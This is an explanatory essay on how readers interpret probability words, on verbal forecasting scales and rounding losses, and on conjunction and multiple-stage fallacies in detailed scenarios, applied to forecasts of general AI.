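The survey also asked people what the deadline "the next few years" meant, and 19% chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five. Forecasts about general AI rely on such phrases at least as much as on "likely". People presumably differ at least as widely over what Amodei's "near future" means.

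More recent surveys had similar results. The polling company YouGov asked Britons to rate 16 words from 0 to 10, and "likely" averaged 6.65, close to the analysts' 70%. In *CAPphrase*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski collected answers on 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz. Jon Minton analysed the data in *probability phrases* and found that "may happen", "might happen" and "could happen" all had a median of 40%, with answers spread widely on both sides. People disagreed most about "realistic possibility". The middle half of the answers covered 35 percentage points, with most people near 60% and a sizeable minority below 30%. People who choose to take a quiz about probability are probably more careful with these words than the average newspaper reader, so the general public's answers may vary more.

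Positive and negative probability words aren't symmetric. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) draws on a summary of 20 studies of how people interpret such words, in which the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% instead of 100%. A forecaster may therefore mean the same thing by "AGI is unlikely to arrive by 2035" and "AGI is likely not to arrive by 2035", but readers of the first sentence will, on average, give AGI by 2035 a probability 15 points lower than readers of the second.

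Petridis and colleagues tested whether language models interpret these words as people do by giving 11 expressions to 19 models. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. Interpretations again differed most for "possible". People split between readings close to zero and readings close to 50%, averaging about 37%, while the models averaged about 51%. The models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher probabilities than people do. In another test, each model turned a number into a phrase and later turned its own phrase back into a number. Most were reasonably consistent, but a few returned numbers no closer to the originals than chance would produce.

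### Whether official scales help

An official scale can only work if writers use it. Friedman and colleagues point to the January 2017 American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The report printed the scale, with 14 terms in seven steps, but its key judgments used none of those terms and gave levels of confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Confidence is supposed to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, so a person can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Readers of the report had to guess whether "high confidence" also meant a high probability.

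The meanings a scale assigns to words can also conflict with the meanings readers already give them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a "Probability Yardstick" of standard phrases. The yardstick has traditionally put "realistic possibility" at 40 to 50%, which falls between the answers of the two groups of readers in Kucharski's quiz. Petridis and colleagues note that people follow official guidelines less consistently when the phrase is negative.

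In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked people what probability phrases meant to them in statements about climate change and built new scales from the answers. They then tested these against the scale of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, with two fresh groups of people. The new scales communicated the intended probabilities better, and a similar approach worked for intelligence analysts. This is good evidence that a badly chosen scale causes some of the misreading. But a scale fitted to the average reader does little for a word like "possible", because readers split into two groups over its meaning and the average falls between them, describing few people in either.

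A simpler remedy is to print the range next to the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". Readers don't have to remember the scale or look for it at the back of the report, and a reader who would have guessed 90% can see that the writer means less. But adding a range doesn't make the phrase easier to calculate with. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Tran and colleagues gave people problems that required combining probabilities. People given single numbers were more accurate and consistent than people given words, partly because they calculated more often and guessed less. Ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 gave no advantage over words.

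Keeping the word may still be worthwhile, because it can also imply a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. Clark's 30% could be described as "It is unlikely that AI will automate its own research by 2027", which sounds like advice to wait, or as "There is some chance that it will", which sounds like advice to prepare. A forecaster who uses only words may therefore give advice without meaning to, while one who uses only a number leaves the reader to decide what to do.

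Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, suggests that people prefer to express probabilities in words because it is easier and more natural, and because words let them show that they are unsure of the judgment itself. But in a later review, Dhami and Mandel concluded that recipients prefer precise numbers when a decision has serious consequences.

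### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

To estimate how much would still be lost if every reader understood every word perfectly, Friedman and colleagues made numerical forecasts coarser. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, leaving out anyone who made fewer than 25 forecasts in a year.

One study compared four ways of expressing a probability in words. The coarsest was the "estimative verb", as in the 2002 American report that began a claim about Iraqi chemical weapons with "we assess that". From this, readers learn only that the analysts think the claim is probably true, so it divides the range from 0 to 100% into two bins. A scale of low, moderate and high confidence has three bins. The other two systems have seven bins each, with equal steps in an older scale and narrow steps at each end in the 2015 scale.

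Each forecast was then replaced with the midpoint of its bin and scored again. A forecast of 90% becomes 87.5% on the 2015 scale, about 93% with seven equal bins, 83.3% with three and 75% with two. In the two-bin version, rounding worsens the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) from 0.01 to 0.0625 if the event happens, but improves it if the event doesn't happen, because the rounded forecast is less confident.

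Over many forecasts, these gains and losses partly cancel, leaving a net loss. For a forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, the average loss is the square of the distance between 90% and the midpoint of its bin. That is 0.0225 with two bins, 0.0044 with three and about 0.0006 on the 2015 scale. Halving the distance cuts the loss to a quarter, so the first few steps added to a scale recover most of the lost accuracy.

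Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so Friedman and colleagues analyzed each question separately. They averaged a group's Brier scores before and after rounding and calculated the percentage change. The table gives the mean change across all questions, with the median in brackets. Higher percentages mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| Group | Starting Brier score | 2015 scale | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
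|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

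The superforecasters' 562% is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, and a few easy questions dominate it. It can't be the change in their average score, because that would mean a rise from 0.093 to about 0.62, and a forecaster who says only 25% or 75% can't score worse than 0.5625, even by being wrong every time. If a group says 98% and the event happens, its score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but an increase of only about 0.06. On a hard question where the group's score starts at 0.25, the same increase would be 25%.

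The median is a better guide to a typical question. By that measure, superforecasters' scores still more than double with two bins, but from a very low base, and their loss on the 2015 scale is 1.7%. The pattern across the groups is more informative than any single percentage. Forecasters who knew more lost more, so a system that allows only "we judge" or "we assess" removes the most information from the people most worth hearing.

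The 2015 scale does better than seven equal bins for superforecasters because its end steps are narrow. Superforecasters often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, and a forecast of 99% becomes 97% on the 2015 scale but 93% with equal bins. Untrained people working alone gained nothing from the narrow ends, and the scale's wide "likely" and "unlikely" steps made their median loss slightly larger.

Ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities carried little extra information. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in the top and bottom seventh of the range, rounding slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, and under the logarithmic rule it also improved the mean. Moore and colleagues found that volunteers who declared themselves certain were right only 84% of the time, which helps explain the improvement, since rounding 100% down to 93% reduced the penalty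 for overconfidence. Rounding worsened superforecasters' scores in every part of the range.

### What rounding can't measure

The project asked everyone for numbers, so the test can't show how people would have forecast in words. Choosing a number may make people think harder, in which case using words loses more than the test measured. Or some people might judge better in the language they normally use. Friedman and colleagues argue that an analyst has to place a judgment somewhere on the range before choosing a phrase for it. They add that randomly assigning people to use words or numbers would create a new difficulty, since nobody can score "high confidence" without deciding whether it means 70% or 90%.

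The rounding also assumes that readers know which range the word stands for and take its midpoint. The surveys show that real readers don't do this. The percentages in the table therefore include only the loss from using coarse categories, and misreading causes further loss.

The most serious limit on applying Friedman and colleagues' results to general AI is the short horizon of the forecasts they studied, which were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. To check whether a few easy late forecasts had produced the result, they set aside 109,240 forecasts that were made less than two weeks before closing and gave a probability within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. They divided the rest into three equal groups by time remaining and found that rounding reduced accuracy in each. This suggests that the result holds for forecasts some months ahead, but they had no forecasts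 with horizons of several years.

Whether rounding properly measures precision is also disputed. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal bins at which they could no longer detect a loss from rounding. That number was 6.1 for the average question and 11.3 for the average superforecaster. In their statistical model, it was below four for an ordinary forecaster of average accuracy. These thresholds depend on the amount of data. With more forecasts, smaller losses become detectable and the number of bins goes up, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that most people have only about four levels of belief. A person's judgment more plausibly has a margin of error that shrinks gradually with skill.

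Another objection is that equal steps in probability don't represent equal changes in certainty. Moving from 50% to 54% hardly changes the chance of being wrong, while moving from 95% to 99% cuts it to a fifth and raises the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. If precision is measured by how many times the odds double, the 2015 scale's top step, from 95 to 99%, covers 2.4 doublings, and its middle step, from 45 to 55%, covers only 0.6. The steps that span the fewest percentage points therefore cover the most doublings. The Brier score obscures this because it hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, and the bottom step of a verbal scale doesn't distinguish them at all.

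The main alternative to rounding is to add noise. The analyst converts each forecast to the logarithm of its odds, shifts it up or down by a random amount, scores it again, and increases the shifts until the scores get noticeably worse. The argument is that if small shifts worsen a forecaster's scores, the forecaster must have been precise. This method avoids a problem with rounding, which can improve a small set of forecasts by luck, for instance by moving a forecast from 75% to 83% for an event that then happens.

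But random shifts of this kind worsen every forecaster's expected score under the logarithmic rule, even that of one who invents the last digit. Rounding works better for invented digits, because removing them improves the average score if they are random. Neither method can be used to judge a single forecast. Someone who counts 17 red marbles among the 52 in an urn and someone who picks 32.7% because they like how it sounds will give the same probability of drawing a red marble, so they will always receive the same score.

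### Clark's forecast on a seven-step scale

On the 2015 scale, Clark's 60% for automated AI research by the end of 2028 becomes "likely", and his 30% for the end of 2027 becomes "unlikely". A reader who takes the midpoints of those ranges gets 67.5% and 32.5%. If Clark's numbers are well calibrated, this worsens the Brier score by about 0.006 for the 60% and about 0.0006 for the 30%. The true loss is probably smaller, because nobody has shown that forecasts of general AI years ahead are accurate enough for the difference between 60% and 67.5% to mean much. In the tournament, the least accurate group lost about half a per cent on the 2015 scale.

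The 2015 scale would even have made one of Clark's statements clearer. When he used "more likely" in October, readers could not tell whether his 30% for 2027 had risen to 35% or to 50%. With the scale, he would have had to choose between "unlikely" for 35% and "roughly even" for 50%.

More is lost when somebody needs to calculate with the probabilities. Clark's two numbers imply a chance of about 43% for 2028 if 2027 ends without such a system. From the two words, a reader knows only that the earlier probability is between 20% and 45% and the later one between 55% and 80%, so that chance could be anywhere from 18% to 75%. The ministry in the earlier example should buy its precaution at any probability above 20%, so "unlikely" is just enough to justify the purchase. If the threshold were 25%, the ministry could not decide from the word alone.

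Forecasts lose much more precision when their words have no scale. From a bare "likely", a cautious reader can infer only that the forecaster puts the chance above 50%. This is the two-bin case, which made the average forecaster's score 31% worse. A reader can't infer even that much from "could". Suppose a reader takes Amodei's "could" to mean 40%, the median in Kucharski's quiz. The squared error is 0.14 if Amodei meant 2%, and 0.16 if he meant 80%. Either is about 25 times the squared error from putting Clark's 60% on the official scale.

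## Why added detail makes a scenario more believable

Adding a Chinese laboratory to Clark's forecast would make it less probable but might make it more convincing, particularly if the addition included a cause, such as a state programme that gives one laboratory most of the country's chips. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with problems unrelated to AI.

The conjunction rule states that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. The proof takes one line, because B has to happen either with A or without it:

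P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A and B).

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. This is an error whether or not one event causes another, and wherever the probabilities come from. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported tests of more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Their results show that the error is real and persistent, but not how common it is in everyday judgment, because they designed the problems to produce it.

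### Forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also completely suspend relations. Neither group saw the other's question. Tversky and Kahneman also asked the analysts about oil, and 245 Canadian students about a flood.

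| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and US–Soviet break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

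The averages are geometric means, which suit an answer scale with steps as uneven as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The forecasters rated the invasion and the break together as more than three times as probable as the break alone. But a break happens whenever both events happen, so it must be at least as probable as the pair. It should be more probable, since the two countries could also have broken off relations over something other than Poland. If an invasion accounted for half the chance of a break, people who accepted the 0.47% estimate for the pair should have put the break at 0.94%, nearly seven times the first group's figure.

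For a rare disaster, a factor of three can determine whether a precaution is worth taking, and the error went the same way in all three items. The gap looks smaller on the answer sheet, where 0.1% and 0.5% were neighbouring options, and few people have a feel for the difference between one chance in 700 and one in 200.

### Why the longer version feels likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer.

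Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well each description resembles what they know of Linda, and give that as the probability. A feminist bank teller resembles her more than a bank teller does. When 88 other students ranked a longer list of statements about Linda by resemblance, their average ranking almost exactly matched the rankings by probability, with a correlation of 0.98. When the description of Linda said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

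Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. One of the problems given to 103 hospital doctors described a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes breathlessness and very rarely causes partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank "breathlessness and partial paralysis" as more probable than "partial paralysis". Across the problems, an average of 91% made this error when both options were on the list they ranked. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Even then, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and saw just the two statements about Linda rated the combination as more probable.

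Added detail can also make a forecast about AI more believable by making it resemble a familiar story. Most readers know stories about arms races, so a forecast that two companies will race to build general AI may seem more likely if it adds that one of them will cut corners on safety.

The Istanbul questions seem to work through cause and effect. An invasion of Poland would be a good reason for a diplomatic break, and Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. The probability of a break after an invasion is much higher, and it raises their estimate of the probability of both. A problem about a health survey shows how much the causal link matters. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart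 attack. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the two-part statement so that one man had had a heart attack and another, unrelated man was over 55. The separate probabilities were the same, but the error rate fell to 29%.

A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several conclusions the police might reach. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, compared with 50% when the killing was described as a way to stop the employee talking to the police. In problems like this, a motive tended to raise the judged probability if it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely and was not the first thing that would come to mind. That last condition may explain why the effect was smaller for the oil question than for the one about Poland, since anyone who imagines Americans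 using 30% less oil will already be thinking of high prices.

### Unpacking

Tversky and Derek Koehler later published a general account of such judgments, *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Unpacking an event, which means describing it by listing particular ways it could happen, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

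The theory also predicts how such judgments add up. People's probabilities for "general AI by 2035" and "no general AI by 2035" should total about 100%. But suppose they separately judge the probability of general AI from larger language models, from some new method and from copying the human brain. They might say 20%, 12% and 8%, a total of 40%, but give only 30% for general AI by any route. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions and found that this excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies.

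The Linda experiments contain an example of unpacking. Students rated how likely statements about Linda were on a scale from 1 to 9. One group gave an average of 3.3 to her being a bank teller. Another group gave 3.9 to her being a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", so mentioning feminism raised the rating even though the event was the same. A third group gave 4.5 to her being both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

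Scenarios about general AI usually describe its arrival in detail but reduce the alternative to "or it takes longer". A sceptic could lower the same readers' estimates by listing a chip shortage, a war over Taiwan, a licensing law and a stall in research, even if the readers already knew these things could happen. Tversky and Kahneman noted a related bias in 1983. People who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

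### Writing the scenario oneself

The people in these experiments read descriptions written by others, but forecasters often imagine the future for themselves. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reviews how doing so affects confidence. People asked to imagine or explain an event become more convinced that it will happen. Considering several scenarios lowered confidence in studies where people wrote the scenarios themselves, but raised it in studies where the researchers supplied them. If that pattern holds for AI, reading a published scenario with two endings could make people more confident in their forecasts.

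In their own experiments, Newby-Clark and colleagues measured predicted completion dates instead of confidence. They asked 81 students to pick an assignment due within three weeks and describe how they would complete it, either realistically, in the best case or in the worst case. The realistic descriptions were close to the best-case ones and mentioned an average of 0.5 problems, compared with 5.9 in the worst-case descriptions. Students who described a worst case said they would finish most of a day late if it happened, but like the other students, they actually expected to finish more than a day early. On average across all three groups, students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it.

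In a later experiment, students wrote both a best case and a worst case. Their final predictions were no different from those of students who had written nothing, although the worst-case dates were closer to the truth on average. This seems to contrast with Koriat and colleagues' finding that writing down a reason against an answer reduced overconfidence. The worst cases may have had no effect because the students found them implausible. In the first experiment, students rated their worst cases 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility and their realistic descriptions 8.6.

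Wishful thinking probably played a part too, because people who predicted when somebody else would finish did consider pessimistic scenarios. This suggests that the head of an AI company is more likely than an outside forecaster to ignore the worst case when forecasting the company's next model. But a student essay due in three weeks differs greatly from general AI, for which nobody has set a deadline.

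### What people mean by "probable"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long disputed that these answers are errors. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed mistakes in this research don't violate probability theory. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that "probable" can mean plausible, credible or supported by evidence in everyday language. People also expect whatever they are told to be relevant, but Linda's life story is irrelevant to the mathematical question, because feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. They therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the story matter, and on that meaning the longer description may well be the better answer.

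To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase overall was "possibility". In a second study, some students first rated how typical a bank teller Linda was, so they had already used the description when they were asked about probability. This cut the error rate from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

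The error rate fell most when the question asked about numbers of people. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women who resembled Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and three of 23 did in another. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, the error rate was 67%. They conclude that the word "probability" causes much of the error. They attribute a little under half of the improvement to asking for estimates instead of rankings.

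Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that people make fewer errors when asked for frequencies rather than percentages. In another version of their health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" cut this to 25%, and also asking for the number of men over 55 cut it to 11%. They attributed this to people picturing a crowd, which lets them see that one group lies inside the other.

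They had also tried to rule out confusion over the word "probable" by not using it. In one experiment, 125 students could win $25 if the colour sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green, even though the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that some students may have thought the order didn't matter, in which case the longer sequence was the better bet. On the Linda problem, the error rate fell to 56% when people were asked to bet. Confusion over the word may therefore explain part of the effect, but a majority still chose a bet that could never do better than the other.

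*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a blog post by Jason Collins, quotes at length the two sides' 1996 exchange. Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. When the same students estimated the numbers of bank tellers and of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. When separate groups made the two estimates, the group asked about feminist bank tellers gave higher numbers, even with the question worded as a frequency. Gigerenzer answered that nobody had been inconsistent, since no student had made both judgments. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to rejecting a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs.

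Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig later agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether stating the problem in frequencies removes the conjunction effect, and whether some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. The experiments narrowed the dispute but did not settle it.

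In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect again for Linda, and found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains it. But they did not find the effect for a second character, James, and the entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed. The Linda result therefore looks solid, but other stories may not produce the same effect.

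The evidence from separate groups matters most for forecasts about general AI, because someone who reads a scenario, much like the forecasters in Istanbul, usually sees one detailed story without a bare version to compare it with. Those forecasters also answered in percentages, so it is hard to argue that they meant "plausible". Gigerenzer and Hertwig's objection applies to a reader who calls *AI 2027* "quite probable" in conversation. That reader may only mean that the story makes sense, and commits no fallacy unless someone turns the remark into a number.

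The research also suggests a remedy, which is to estimate the probability of the outcome alone and the probability of the full story side by side. A forecaster could imagine 1,000 ways the next decade might go, count those with general AI by 2035, and then count how many of those also have it arriving the way the story describes. The experiments did not test this method on one-off events.

### "Burdensome Details"

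Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, introduced many readers interested in that subject to the Istanbul experiment in a September 2007 blog post, "Conjunction Fallacy". He argued that adding detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In a follow-up, "Burdensome Details", he urged people to feel each added detail as a burden on the whole claim. As recently as September 2025, somebody linked to the first post in a discussion of a piece called "My AI Predictions for 2027".

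Yudkowsky's rule is right about whole stories. A scenario with 30 details comes true only if all 30 do, and the next step is to work out how quickly their combined probability shrinks. But readers of an AI scenario often care more about the outcome than about the whole story, and the rule gives less guidance about outcomes. One commenter on the original post said that knowing about the fallacy would not have helped much in Istanbul. A forecaster who suspects that the estimates for the detailed and short versions are inconsistent still can't tell whether the first is too high or the second is too low.

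Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities. The first group may have thought a break in relations improbable because they couldn't think of a reason for it. If so, the mention of Poland gave the second group useful information, and the first group's estimate of 0.14% needed the most correction.

### Details that reveal a new route

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of general AI by 2035. She then reads a scenario in which the breakthrough comes on a winter night in a laboratory outside Zurich, while two exhausted engineers watch the test results arrive. The scene is easy to picture, but it gives her no new reason to expect general AI, so her estimate should stay at 30%. The chance of that particular scenario is tiny.

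In another scenario, no single model ever becomes that capable. Companies connect hundreds of specialised systems, each good at one kind of work, until together they can do most of what people do. If the forecaster had never considered this, she has learned of a new route to the outcome. Suppose she thinks there is an 8% chance that general AI arrives this way by 2035 and that no single model gets there first. She can then reason that

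P(general AI by 2035) = 30% + 8% = 38%.

The conjunction rule still holds, because the new story is less likely (8%) than the outcome (now 38%). If the story also names the company and the month, its probability may fall below 1%, but the outcome's probability stays at 38%.

She should raise her estimate by the full eight points only if her 30% included nothing for routes she hadn't thought of. Careful forecasters usually include something for these. If five of her 30 points were for such routes, her 30% probably already included part of the 8%, and her new estimate should be between 30% and 38%. Someone who reads many AI scenarios and adds the full amount each time will eventually exceed 100%.

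A simple way to tell the two kinds of detail apart is to remove one and see whether the story still explains the outcome. The first story still has its large model without Zurich and the engineers, but the second no longer explains how general AI arrives if the connected systems are removed. The test is harder to apply to details that belong to both kinds, such as a named government that pays for the connections. It also can't show whether the route would work, which depends on evidence about the technology.

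Details of this second kind are hard to judge because they are also the most persuasive. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, the motives that most reliably raised students' estimates were plausible ones the students hadn't thought of, and readers hope to find such causes in a scenario. The same sentence can therefore inform one reader and mislead another who had already included that cause in their estimate.

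Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. A scenario sets a lower bound because an outcome must be at least as probable as any story that contains it. A reader who gives a story a probability of 8% should therefore give the outcome at least 8%.

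They also saw that people can have good reason to prefer a less probable statement. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, "AI will change some jobs by 2035" is almost certain to come true but is too vague to help anyone plan.

### Tests involving AI

None of the human experiments used a scenario about AI, so we can only guess how large the effect is for AI forecasts. It could be larger than in the Istanbul experiment, because readers have no record of past general AIs to keep their estimates down. It could also be smaller, because people who follow AI forecasts have often heard of the conjunction fallacy, though the results from doctors and statistics students give little reason to rely on that.

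A fair test would need three groups. The first would estimate the chance of general AI by 2035 without reading anything. The second would read a scenario and estimate the chance that the whole story comes true. The third would read the same scenario but estimate only the chance of general AI by 2035. If the second group's figure were higher than the first's, the test would repeat the Istanbul result, and the third group's figure would help explain it. If the third group's figure were higher than the second's, people might simply have learned from the scenario about a route to general AI they had overlooked. If it were lower, people would be rating the whole story as more likely than its outcome alone, even after reading the same text.

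In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested whether Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use, commits the conjunction fallacy. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the classic version of the problem, but on an adapted version it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

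The researchers then wrote 30 new problems and ran each one 500 times. Jev gave the wrong answer in 54% of the responses, slightly worse than chance, but its errors followed a pattern. It was always right on 11 problems and always wrong on nine, and on two others its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which answer came first. The perfect score on the classic problem may mean that the problem was in Jev's training data, though Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish this. The results don't show how people read AI scenarios, but they are a reason to use new examples, with the answers in both orders, to test any software that ranks scenarios by probability.

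## Working out the probability of a many-step AI scenario

To find the probability of a whole story about general AI, a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of its steps, giving each one the probability it would have if all the earlier steps had already happened. For three steps, this chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The product of the steps' probabilities shrinks quickly as steps are added. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten steps at 90% each give 35%. A 30-step scenario has an even chance only if each step is nearly 98% likely, given that the earlier steps have happened.

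The chain rule is a theorem, so it holds for every scenario. People still get wrong answers from it, often because they put in the wrong numbers. They may also calculate the probability of only one path to an outcome when they want the outcome's total probability.

### Steps that share a cause

Imagine a scenario in which one company automates its programming by 2028, automates its AI research by 2030 and builds general AI by 2033. Suppose all three steps depend on whether today's training methods still have plenty of room to improve, and there is a 50% chance that they do. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if they do and a 10% chance if they don't.

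A forecaster who can't tell which kind of world she lives in should give each step, taken alone, a probability of 50%. If she multiplies those figures, she gets 12.5%. The true figure is nearly three times as high:

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

The chain rule gives the same answer if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Once the company has automated its programming, the forecaster should be 90% sure that she lives in the favourable kind of world. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. By the same reasoning, the third step has a probability of 89% once the first two have happened. The probability of all three is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%.

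Multiplying separate figures can also give too high an answer, because one step may provoke a reaction that makes the next less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident next year, and a 50% chance that companies release much more powerful systems the year after. If an accident would cut the chance of those releases to 20%, the probability of both is 10%, not the 25% that simple multiplication gives.

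### Other routes to the same outcome

If general AI could arrive by three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance of general AI is about 49%. A forecaster who carefully worked through the steps of only one route would estimate 20%.

The total depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. If all three need the same scarce chips, they will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail together, the total is only 20%. If no two of them could both succeed, it is 60%.

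*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing routes to an outcome can also mislead, by making the estimate too high. Ten independent routes at a modest-sounding 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, and a writer can always raise the total by adding another. Readers are unlikely to object, because breaking an event down into the ways it could happen makes it seem more probable.

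### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance should then have been 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, uses this case to introduce an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky named. Silver certainly knew that he had to use conditional probabilities, but the entry suggests that he pictured the later stages as they looked to him in August, when he should have pictured them as they would look after Trump had surprised everybody four times. People seem to change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

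Arbital adds that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone who wants a low forecast, such as a sceptic, can push it towards zero by listing more stages. Readers who know about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they hesitate to put 90% on a late stage. Those who know about the conjunction fallacy may also find a long list of stages more persuasive than they should.

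One election can't show that 2% was a bad forecast in August, as the entry acknowledges. Market prices also reflected seven months of news, some of which nobody could have inferred from the first four stages alone. But the criticism of the 50% figures for the last two stages is sound, because a candidate who keeps winning has shown that he is popular with the people who will vote next.

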